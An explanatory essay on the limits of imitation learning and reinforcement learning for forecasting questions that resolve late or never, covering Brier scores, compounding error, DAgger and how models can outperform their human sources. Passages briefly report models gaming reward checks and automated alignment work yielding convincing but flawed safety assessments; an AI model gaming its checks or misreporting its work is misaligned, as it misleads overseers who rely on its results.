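# Training AI on questions whose answers come late or never: the limits of imitation learning and reinforcement learning

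## Questions whose answers come fast, late or never

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one word or word fragment at a time. The chat assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run on such models. What a model can do depends largely on its training, most of which uses two methods. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce what human demonstrators have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Imitation learning therefore requires good answers that people have already given, while RL requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones during training.

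Many questions offer neither. "Will world coal consumption in 2040 be below half its 2025 level?" has a definite answer, but nobody will know it before 2041. Nobody will ever know whether a particular patient would have done better without an operation, though that question arguably has an answer too. How to train a model to answer such questions well is an open problem that people concerned with AI safety were discussing several years before ChatGPT appeared.

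### An expert who only wants a high score

Andreas Stuhlmüller, president and founder of the research group Ought, illustrated the problem in a 2019 talk. In his example, you wear glasses and wonder whether to have laser eye surgery. Many experts could help, including doctors, former patients and perhaps one day machines, but each cares only about the score you give to the answer. For a human expert the score might be your payment, and for a machine it might be the reward in its training. Can you arrange the scoring so that such an expert helps you as much as one who cares about your interests?

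The results of an expert's advice sometimes take ten years or longer to arrive, Stuhlmüller pointed out, and even then they can be hard to interpret. Checking the expert's reasoning instead is hard when you know too little to do the reasoning yourself, which is why you went to an expert. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of the talk, describes two imaginary replies to a question about eye surgery. One expert advises against the surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it will save more money and time than it takes. Both sound fine to somebody who knows little about eyes, so that person can't tell which one to reward.

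The selfish expert is a deliberately harsh assumption, and Stuhlmüller thought one would have to assume more about experts in the end. For a model in RL it is close to literal, since this kind of training changes the model only through the score. If graders prefer confident answers, the model learns confidence. (Ought's own remedy was to break a hard question into smaller ones that the asker can check.)

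Stuhlmüller distinguished closed tasks, such as winning a game of Go or selling Bob a book, from open-ended ones, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will help Bob. In an open-ended task, working out what success means is a large part of the job. The distinction is real, but it doesn't depend on how soon the answer comes. The coal question is as closed as a game of Go, because everyone can agree today on what would count as a yes, but a trainer will have no answer to use for about fifteen years.

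### What each stage of training needs

Developers usually train a language model in three stages.

The longest stage of training is next-word prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually follows would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model gave the word 50%, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave the word 1%, the penalty is 4.6. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, and a good deal of reasoning. The training signal is the next word, which is always available because somebody has already written the document. An article from 2026 about coal in 2040 therefore works as well as any other text. The model learns from it what people in 2026 write about coal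 in 2040, and the penalty doesn't depend on whether they are right.

The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write questions and the kind of answer they would like to see, and the model trains on these with much the same arithmetic as before. The training signal is a whole answer from a person who can do the task, and that answer has to exist before this stage begins.

In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, often many to the same question. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. Each answer receives a single number as its score, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score must arrive before the update that uses it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes the training of models that operate computer interfaces, states that every attempt must end in a signal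 that a program can verify. Each training task therefore has its own checking program, which must return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a correctly finished one.

When no program can judge an answer, developers pay people to do it. Mercor, which recruits these people, told CBS News for *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and one of its listings for psychiatry experts offered up to $350. A person can rate an answer within minutes, which is fast enough for the RL stage, but the rating only records an expert's opinion at the time. That may be all anyone wants for a creative writing exercise, but an expert can approve of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

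### Three cases

When a model writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, a computer can run the code and show within seconds or minutes whether it passes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking scripts that inspect files, validate computed values or measure how long the code takes to run. Even with such fast answers, it takes work to make the checks hard to cheat. The developers gave an agent (a model that acts through a computer) a full list of known tricks for earning the reward without doing the task, let it attack their checks, and threw out every task it managed to cheat on.

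With a reliable checker, even a weak model can solve a problem by making many attempts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts as roughly 1 − e^(−pk), where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. If p is 1% and the model makes 300 attempts, that chance is about 95%, and the checker picks out the attempt that worked. Asking the same model 300 times about coal in 2040 produces 300 probabilities and no way to choose among them.

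The coal question is one whose answer comes late. Forecasters call the moment when a question's true answer becomes known its resolution. The coal question will resolve when a statistical body publishes its figure for 2040, presumably in 2041. The forecast horizon is the time from the date of the forecast to the resolution, which is about fifteen years for a forecast made in 2026. The feedback delay, the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right, is just as long. Neither depends much on how long the work takes. A model might write the forecast in a minute, while a programming job could take a skilled engineer a month and then be checked by a test that runs in ten seconds.

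The surgery question is one whose answer never comes. Let Y1 be how well the patient fares with the operation, and Y0 how well the same patient would fare without it. The answer is the difference, Y1 − Y0, but only one of these numbers can ever be observed, whatever the patient decides. A randomised trial helps because it can compare a thousand people who had surgery with a thousand who did not, but it estimates only the average difference for the group. The difference for this patient, given the condition of their eyes and how much they dislike glasses, may be far from that average. If the patient has the surgery and is pleased with it ten years later, that is evidence about Y1 only.

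### Late is not the same as costly, vague or disputed

AI researchers often sort tasks into easy to verify and hard to verify. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly contrasts mathematics and code, which give clear right-or-wrong signals, with ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning, which have no true answer to check responses against mechanically. The coal forecast fits neither description, because it has a true answer that isn't available yet.

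*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. A question can be hard to train on only because checking is slow. Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

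Separating the difficulties matters because they have different solutions. The table shows whether money would resolve each one, and whether waiting would.

| What stands in the way | Example | Would money settle it? | Would waiting settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Checking every claim in a long essay | Yes | No |
| Vague wording | "Write a good company culture document" | Only once somebody decides what "good" means | No |
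| Dispute over taste or values | "Make this game more fun" | No | No |
| Danger | Releasing an untrustworthy AI system to see what it does | No | Only after the harm |
| Date | Coal consumption in 2040 | No | Yes, in 2041 |
| Missing alternative | The same patient without the surgery | No | No |

The effort of checking answers is the easiest of these obstacles to reduce. Wei notes that a developer can often do most of the work once, in advance, by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, after which each check takes little effort. But no one can yet write an answer key for questions about what will happen in 2040.

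Vagueness often comes from how a question is worded. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough test: two experts each write a checking program from the problem description, and a solution that passes one should pass the other. The coal question might fail this test because it leaves open whether consumption is measured in tonnes or energy content, and whose statistics count. If the figure for 2040 came out near the halfway mark, two honest judges could reach opposite verdicts. Naming the unit and the publisher would fix this, but the answer would come just as late. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check.

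Disputes are harder to resolve, because more detailed wording does not remove them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* treats subjective disagreement as noise in the reward. It contrasts tasks that have this noise with "ideally verifiable" ones, where a checker with the right extra information can decide quickly. By that definition the coal question looks ideally verifiable, but the extra information is a statistical table that nobody can compile for another fifteen years.

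Other questions could be answered quickly, but finding out would be too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this difficulty. The most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to give it to a patient, but the patient may die if it fails. Experiments in a dish are safe, but their results may not match what happens in a body.

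A task may also seem hard to verify only because current models are bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models from a three-year span. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks that people now call fuzzy may likewise become verifiable as models improve. But a better model doesn't change when a question resolves. It may forecast coal better, but a forecast for 2041 still can't be graded until then.

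### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model gives a 20% probability that coal consumption in 2040 will be below half its 2025 level. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If coal stays above half, the forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If coal falls below half, it scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and over many questions one takes the average. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some papers add up the squared differences over both outcomes, which doubles the numbers, and some reverse the sign so that higher is better.)

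Why square the difference? Take a forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p. The score this forecaster expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q, so reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Plain distance is not one, because someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting 0%. An RL system with that reward would learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic penalty used in next-word prediction is also a proper scoring rule, though there the "outcome" is whatever word a person wrote.

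Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. Suppose 30% of the questions in a set resolve yes. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the questions, and gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives 10% to half the questions and 50% to the rest, and is right about both frequencies. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and scores 0.17.

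So even in 2041 we will learn rather little from the coal question. A score of 0.04 would not show that 20% was a sensible forecast, since a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025 on the same outcome. Judging a forecaster takes dozens or hundreds of resolved questions.

### Where such questions come up

Public policy questions usually combine answers that come late with answers that never come. A government weighing a carbon price wants to know emissions in 2040 with the price and without it, but it can observe only one of these, and not until 2040. Long-range plans for power grids or pensions raise the same problem, as do many medical decisions. Stuhlmüller's examples were about giving money away. He asked which causes a donor should support, and how a funder of cancer research can get the best treatment found when the researchers also want impressive papers. He worried that developers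 of machines would optimise whatever they could measure, as Facebook optimised its feed for attention when its users would have preferred something of value.

He also asked "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?", a question AI safety researchers have since taken up. One leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) objects that many tasks in this research lack clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Even without sabotage, it argues, the systems could produce convincing safety assessments with errors nobody catches. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds a comparison with commercial AI work, where even a vague research idea is eventually tested by its effect on benchmark scores or profits. Safety work may lack any such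 test, because the direct one would be to release a dangerous system and see what happens.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much of this research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, but that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main check is that "humans think about it". Where checks fail, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, developers can only hope that a model's ability generalises from other tasks, or fall back on "weaker means like imitation".

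## Why copying human answers carries over human limits

Imitation is a weaker way to train a model, as Karpathy put it, because the model learns to match what people write rather than what happens. Even a model that did this perfectly would make the same mistakes people make.

### What the training penalty measures

Let x be a question and y an answer. Suppose k people write the training data, and let h₁(y|x) be the probability that the first person gives answer y to question x, h₂(y|x) the same for the second person, and so on. If a randomly chosen person answers each question, the answers follow the mixture

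m(y|x) = [h₁(y|x) + h₂(y|x) + … + hₖ(y|x)] / k.

The model gives its own probability f(y|x) to each answer. Training adjusts the model to make the average of −log f(y|x) over the data as small as possible. This is the penalty from next-word prediction, applied to a whole answer. With a very large number of examples, the average for each question approaches a quantity known as the cross-entropy:

H(m, f) = −Σ m(y|x) log f(y|x),

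where the sum runs over all possible answers. To find the model with the lowest penalty, split the sum in two:

H(m, f) = −Σ m(y|x) log m(y|x) + Σ m(y|x) log [m(y|x) / f(y|x)].

The first part depends only on the people, so training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when f and m are the same, so the best possible imitator is the mixture itself.

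Suppose that 30% of the people who answer the coal question write "yes" and 70% write "no". A model that says "yes" with probability 30% gets an average penalty of 0.61. Now suppose that the evidence available in 2026 supports a probability of only 10%. A model that worked this out and said "yes" with probability 10% would get an average penalty of 0.76, and training would push it back towards 30%.

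More human answers don't fix this. With 100 answers to learn from, the observed share of "yes" typically misses the true share by about 4.6 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. More data therefore brings the model's estimate closer to 30%, but the 20-point gap between what people say and what the evidence supports remains.

Imitation still works well for learning facts that people already know and write down. Nearly everyone who writes down the world's coal consumption in 2020 copies a published statistic, so the mixture puts most of its weight on a figure close to the truth. But nobody knows how much coal the world will consume in 2040, so the mixture for that question consists of guesses.

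### The imitator scores the average of its experts

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a statement about performance. The paper gives every answer a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model never sees the reward during training, and the reward is used only to measure how good the model is afterwards. Let R(f) be the average reward when the model answers by drawing at random from its distribution f, and let R(h₁), R(h₂) and so on be the averages for the people, whom the paper calls experts whatever their skill.

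Their Proposition 1 is that at least one expert always does as well as the imitator or better. The proof takes one line:

R(f) = R(m) = [R(h₁) + R(h₂) + … + R(hₖ)] / k ≤ the largest of R(h₁), …, R(hₖ).

The first equality holds because the perfect imitator is the mixture. The second holds because drawing an answer from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that expert answer. An average can't exceed the largest number in it.

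Suppose three experts are right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. A model that imitates each expert equally often is right (60 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 50% of the time, which is better than the worst expert but worse than the best. Training it on more answers from the same three people would not change its accuracy.

The same holds for probability forecasts, with the Brier score in place of the percentage. If the three experts have average Brier scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, a model that picks one of their stated probabilities at random averages 0.20. This is true even when no one can compute the reward. If the surgery question has an answer, some advisers are right about it more often than others, and a model that copies them all is right as often as they are on average.

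The proposition assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any distribution, so it matches the mixture exactly. A real model matches it only approximately, and could fall above or below the average. The proposition also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and that the model samples its answers directly from the distribution it has learned, without favouring likelier ones.

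The proposition doesn't require the experts to write equal shares of the answers, as long as each expert's share is the same for every question. If the 40% expert writes eight answers out of ten and the other two write one each, the imitator is right 43% of the time, which is still a weighted average and below the best expert. Unequal shares are arguably closer to the situation on the internet, where the people who write most about energy needn't be the ones who forecast it best. But if experts mostly answer the questions they know about, or if the developer changes how the model draws its answers, the imitator can outperform the best expert. The paper is mainly about how this can happen, and the proposition identifies the case where it can't.

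### Copying only the best forecasters

The obvious fix is to drop the weaker experts from the data. A model that copies only the 60% expert is right 60% of the time. It still can't beat that expert, but ten points is a large gain. For many purposes, an inexpensive copy of the best human forecaster would be good enough.

Selecting players by skill is easy in chess because finished games continually update each player's rating. Zhang and colleagues worked with about a billion games from the website Lichess. They used the ratings to exclude strong players from the training data, because they wanted to see whether a model could play better than the weak players it learned from. Researchers could also use the ratings to keep only the strongest players.

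Forecasts twenty years ahead have no such ratings, because nobody can find out who is good at them until the twenty years have passed. Even then, telling a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, with the gap at about twice its standard error, takes roughly 200 resolved questions from each. This assumes the questions are independent, which long-range questions seldom are, because a single war or recession could decide dozens of them at once.

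A short record of correct answers is weak evidence of skill, because selecting the people with the best records favours those who were lucky. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven of them will get nine or more right. A model trained to imitate those eleven would be right half the time on new questions.

A cleverer version keeps all the data and labels each example by how well it turned out. The developer then asks the trained model for an example with a high label. Zhang and colleagues point to Decision Transformer, which learns this way from recorded attempts at a task and, unlike selection, can do better than the best attempt in its data when asked for a higher score. But the labels depend on outcomes, so for twenty-year forecasts they would take twenty years to arrive, just as the ratings would.

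Developers must therefore choose forecasters by something other than their long-range record, such as their reputation or their success on questions that resolve within months. Reputation is again a human opinion. Choosing by success on short-range questions assumes that it carries over to long-range ones, which it may not.

### Errors that build up over a long task

In many tasks, unlike in the three-expert example, each step changes what comes next, so a model can perform far worse than the people it copies.

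Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, explains this with a car-racing video game. A program records the screen and the player's steering as the player drives round the track. A learning program then fits a formula that predicts the steering angle from the screen image. The formula predicts the player's steering well, even on images held back from training. Yet when the formula steers, the car soon leaves the road. A small error moves the car away from the middle of the road, where the player nearly always drove. Few training images show the road from this new position, so the next error is more likely and probably larger, and it moves the car even further from the positions covered in training.

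Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated a bound on the loss this can cause. Suppose a task has T steps, the copier has a chance e of departing from the expert at any one step, measured in the situations the expert meets, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. If errors didn't spread, the copier would make about eT of them. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra loss is eT², which grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add that the bound is tight, meaning there are problems on which the loss does grow that fast.

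If a copier agrees with the expert 99% of the time (e = 0.01) on a task of 100 steps (T = 100), eT is 1 and eT² is 100, so in the worst case it could go wrong at every step. The number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and eT².

That paper also explains informally where the square comes from. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the copier gets every later step wrong too, there are T − t + 1 bad steps in total. Multiplying that number by its probability and summing over t gives an average of about 37 bad steps in a 100-step task with e = 0.01. The table gives the same sum for shorter and longer tasks, with the same e.

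| Steps in the task | Bad steps if errors don't spread | Bad steps if the copier never recovers | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

A copier that sometimes recovers from a mistake by accident makes slightly fewer mistakes overall. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for one such case, in which the model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. For the same e and T, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

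Language models can have the same problem. During training they continue text that people wrote, but in use they continue their own text. If a model starts a long analysis of coal demand by misstating how much coal China burns, every later estimate may build on that figure. However, Bagnell notes that T in these formulas is better understood as the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be shorter than the full text. A model that rereads its work and catches the wrong figure therefore has a much shorter T than one that doesn't.

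The standard remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the copier gets into. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), begins with ordinary copying. The copier then performs the task itself, and at every step the expert notes what they would have done, without taking over. The developer adds these notes to the data, trains a new copier on all the data, and repeats. In the racing game, the data soon include many images of a car drifting towards the edge, each with the steering that would bring it back.

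This method guarantees an extra loss of at most about ueT. Here e is the error rate in the copier's own situations, and u is the most loss a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at once, u is about 1, and the extra loss in the 100-step example is about 1 instead of up to 100. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Bagnell reports that plain copying failed three or four times per lap in the game, while DAgger got close to zero failures with the same number of examples. No amount of extra data brought plain copying to that level. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

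Researchers disagree about how much of this is inevitable for plain copying. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid the quadratic growth in the copier's shortfall, even if it may query the expert. The dispute is therefore over which assumptions are realistic. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) assume that the copier can represent the expert exactly and applies one rule at every step. If the copier also trains with the logarithmic penalty, as language models do, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. They tested this by having models copy an expert program at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. With scores adjusted for task length, the gap between copier and expert didn't widen as the task got longer.

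But a language model probably can't represent its experts exactly, since they include everybody who has written on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that the trained model can then be worse than the best model available by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They prove that no variant of next-word prediction removes this growth. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but for one simple class of models they show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient program can use the data to do so. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis co-supervised by Bagnell, likewise argues that learning from a fixed dataset faces basic barriers that interaction overcomes. On balance, compounding error seems to be a real drawback of copying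 for language models, though probably far below the worst case.

Compounding error is also a separate problem from the ceiling. It makes the copier perform worse than its experts, and DAgger can bring it back up to their level but no higher. An energy analyst who reads a model's draft on coal in 2040 can correct the figure for China and say how they would have continued, but they can't tell whether the forecast at the end is right.

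### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), two reinforcement learning researchers, make the best-known case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many abilities to a competent level, but that on its own it "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They give several reasons, and the mathematics of imitation is much more relevant to some than to others.

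One reason is that a model inherits the errors common when its training data was written. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that a model that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from the people of 1,000 years ago might explain it by God. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, the paper argues, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The cross-entropy argument supports this directly for a model trained only to imitate. If every analyst in the training data overestimates how fast power grids change, the mixture of their answers contains the same overestimate, and a model gets the lowest penalty by repeating it.

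They also argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. Proposition 1 only partly supports this. If no expert would ever give a certain answer, the mixture gives it probability zero, and so does the perfect imitator. But the mathematics assumes that the experts have answered every question many times. A real model constantly gets questions that nobody has answered, and has to combine what it learned from different people. Proposition 1 doesn't rule out that some of those combinations are new and correct.

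The proposition assumes unlimited data, so it has no bearing on their claim that the supply of high-quality human data is running out.

Silver and Sutton apply the phrase "an impenetrable ceiling" to reinforcement learning in which a human expert scores the model's answers before anybody has seen the consequences, not to imitation. They argue that a model trained this way can't discover a strategy that is better than the rater realises, because the rater gives it a low score. That is plausible, but Proposition 1 doesn't prove it. The model here isn't copying anyone, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written.

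A narrower claim still holds. A model that only imitates, and answers directly from the distribution it learned, does no better on average than its best source, provided that the same mix of people answers every question. That is still a serious limit for a question about coal in 2040, because the best source may not be very good and nobody can yet say who it is.

Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the world itself instead. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, interacting with a formal proving system. Such a program can check a proof without waiting for any event in the world.

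## When a model trained on human text does better than the people who wrote it

The proof that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source assumes that the same mix of people has answered every question the model will face, and that the model draws its answers at random from what it has learned. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can do better when these assumptions fail: it can cancel out people's independent mistakes, draw on whoever knows the subject, or combine facts that no single person knew all of. Each requires the training data to meet a different condition.

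### Choosing the most common answer

Suppose 50% of people give the right answer to a question, 30% give one wrong answer, and 20% give another. A model that samples answers in those proportions is right half the time, while one that always gives the most probable answer is right every time, because the people who are wrong are divided between two answers.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature. Most programs raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the right answer's share rises to 0.25/0.38, or 66%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top answer takes everything. Zhang and colleagues, whose formula differs slightly but has the same limit, describe this as a majority vote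 among the people in the data. (Strictly, the top answer needs only more votes than any other.)

The vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a misconception. If 60% of the mixture is one wrong answer and 40% is the right one, lowering the temperature makes the model wrong more often, and near zero it is almost always wrong.

| Temperature | Chance of being right: right answer 50%, wrong answers 30% and 20% | Chance of being right: right answer 40%, shared misconception 60% |
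|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The errors in the data therefore need to be scattered, but they don't need to come from many people. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a single author gives the best answer except when picking at random, a model trained to imitate that author and sampled at low temperature outperforms the author.

They tested the idea in chess by training models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on games between real players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw only the text of the games, with no board and no rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strength settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage gives a rating nearer 1450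 for the weaker of them. These models did better than the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from about 38% to 40%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder, and different players blunder differently, so a vote among them removes the blunders.

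The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. 1500-rated players mostly lack the same skills. In positions common enough to measure, moves did vary less in the data that included stronger players. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since stronger players' moves would also vary less simply because more of them find the good move. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

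Abreu and colleagues invented the facts so that they could control exactly which errors the training text contained. They built a network of roughly 54,500 facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and things. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a plausible wrong belief about each of the others. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into paragraphs of text and trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on them. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0 but close to 20% at temperature 1.

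In that experiment, one expert's mistake never made another's more likely. This is seldom true of real sources or of language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

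### Specialists who write about what they know

A model can also do better than every person who wrote its training text, without a vote, when people mostly write about their own subjects. Suppose an energy analyst is right 90% of the time about energy and 50% of the time about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, both score 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples its answers from this mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in both fields. The model's score drops to 70% if each writes half of the text in both fields, and to 58% if each writes only 20% of the text in their own field.

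For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

over the test questions is above zero. Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that each expert writes. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both fields. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. If the analyst is right 90% of the time about everything, the doctor 50%, and the analyst writes 80% of all the text, the product is again 0.24. The model is again right 82% of the time, which is now worse than the analyst.

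To test this route, the researchers divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters, gave the experts different specialities, and varied how closely the experts kept to their specialities when writing. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model was right almost every time. This route can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as they write about the subject less than the experts do.

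People who write a lot about coal surely know more than average about today's power stations. It is less clear that they know more about power stations in 2040, since some write about coal because they sell it or campaign against it.

### Combining what different people know

One person may know who wrote a film, and another may know which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's writer received, but a model that learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues tested such two-step questions with a larger model, the billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples, each using only facts that one expert knew. They then asked it two-step questions that required facts from two experts.

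The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It knew almost all the single facts, so most of its failures came from combining them. Training on more varied phrasings of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the middle step, here the writer's name, raised it to over 60%. Once the middle step is written down, some expert could have answered each remaining question.

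This route requires enough examples of facts being combined. Abreu and colleagues reason that a model could either memorise every two-step example or store each single fact once and learn a rule for combining them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model learns the rule once the examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the rule's complexity. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, the experiment probably met that condition, but the model still got two out of three questions wrong when it had to answer directly.

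This route looks the most useful of the three for questions about coal in 2040. One source covers the ages of China's coal plants, another covers battery prices, and a third covers demand for steel. Few people know all three subjects well, but a model may have read about all of them. However, joining two facts about a film gives a definite answer, while a forecaster still has to weigh ages against prices, and the training text contains no forecasts for 2040 that anyone knows to be well weighed. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", and good judgement about distant events may be a skill that somebody would have to discover.

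### Averaging forecasts

Choosing the most common answer makes sense when one answer is right, but averaging is usually more useful for forecasting a probability. If 70% of people answer "no" to the coal question, a model at temperature zero outputs "no" every time, which doesn't reflect the other 30%. A developer can instead sample many probability estimates from the model at a higher temperature and average them.

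Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Each has a Brier score of (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185. Their average forecast is 0.65 for both events, which scores 0.35² = 0.1225, better than either forecaster's score. If both forecasters instead give 0.4 for both events, each scores 0.36, and so does their average.

In general, the average forecast's Brier score equals the forecasters' mean score minus the variance of their forecasts. In the first case, every forecast lies 0.25 from the average of 0.65, so the variance is 0.0625, and 0.185 − 0.0625 = 0.1225. In the second case, the variance is zero. The average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' mean score, but it improves on it only when they disagree, and averaging can't remove an error they all make.

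Adding more forecasters helps less than one might expect. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies voting on competition mathematics, gives the effective number of independent votes as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts by a model count as only 2.6. If the errors of 100 coal analysts had the same correlation, they would count as 3.3 independent analysts, and at a correlation of 0.8 as 1.2. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use a different strategy on each attempt, but the paper argues that this doesn't work.

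Long-range forecasts are probably more like the case where everybody says 0.4. People forecasting coal use in 2040 rely on much the same statistics and published scenarios, and often on the same theories of how economies grow. If a cheap new source of power appears in 2033, nearly all of them will be wrong in the same direction. For an event next month, forecasters are more likely to have different pieces of information, such as a conversation or a local news story, with errors that partly cancel.

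The forecasts alone can't show how bad the problem is. Analysts may agree because the evidence is good or because they share a mistake, and we need outcomes to tell which.

### Text that reports what happened

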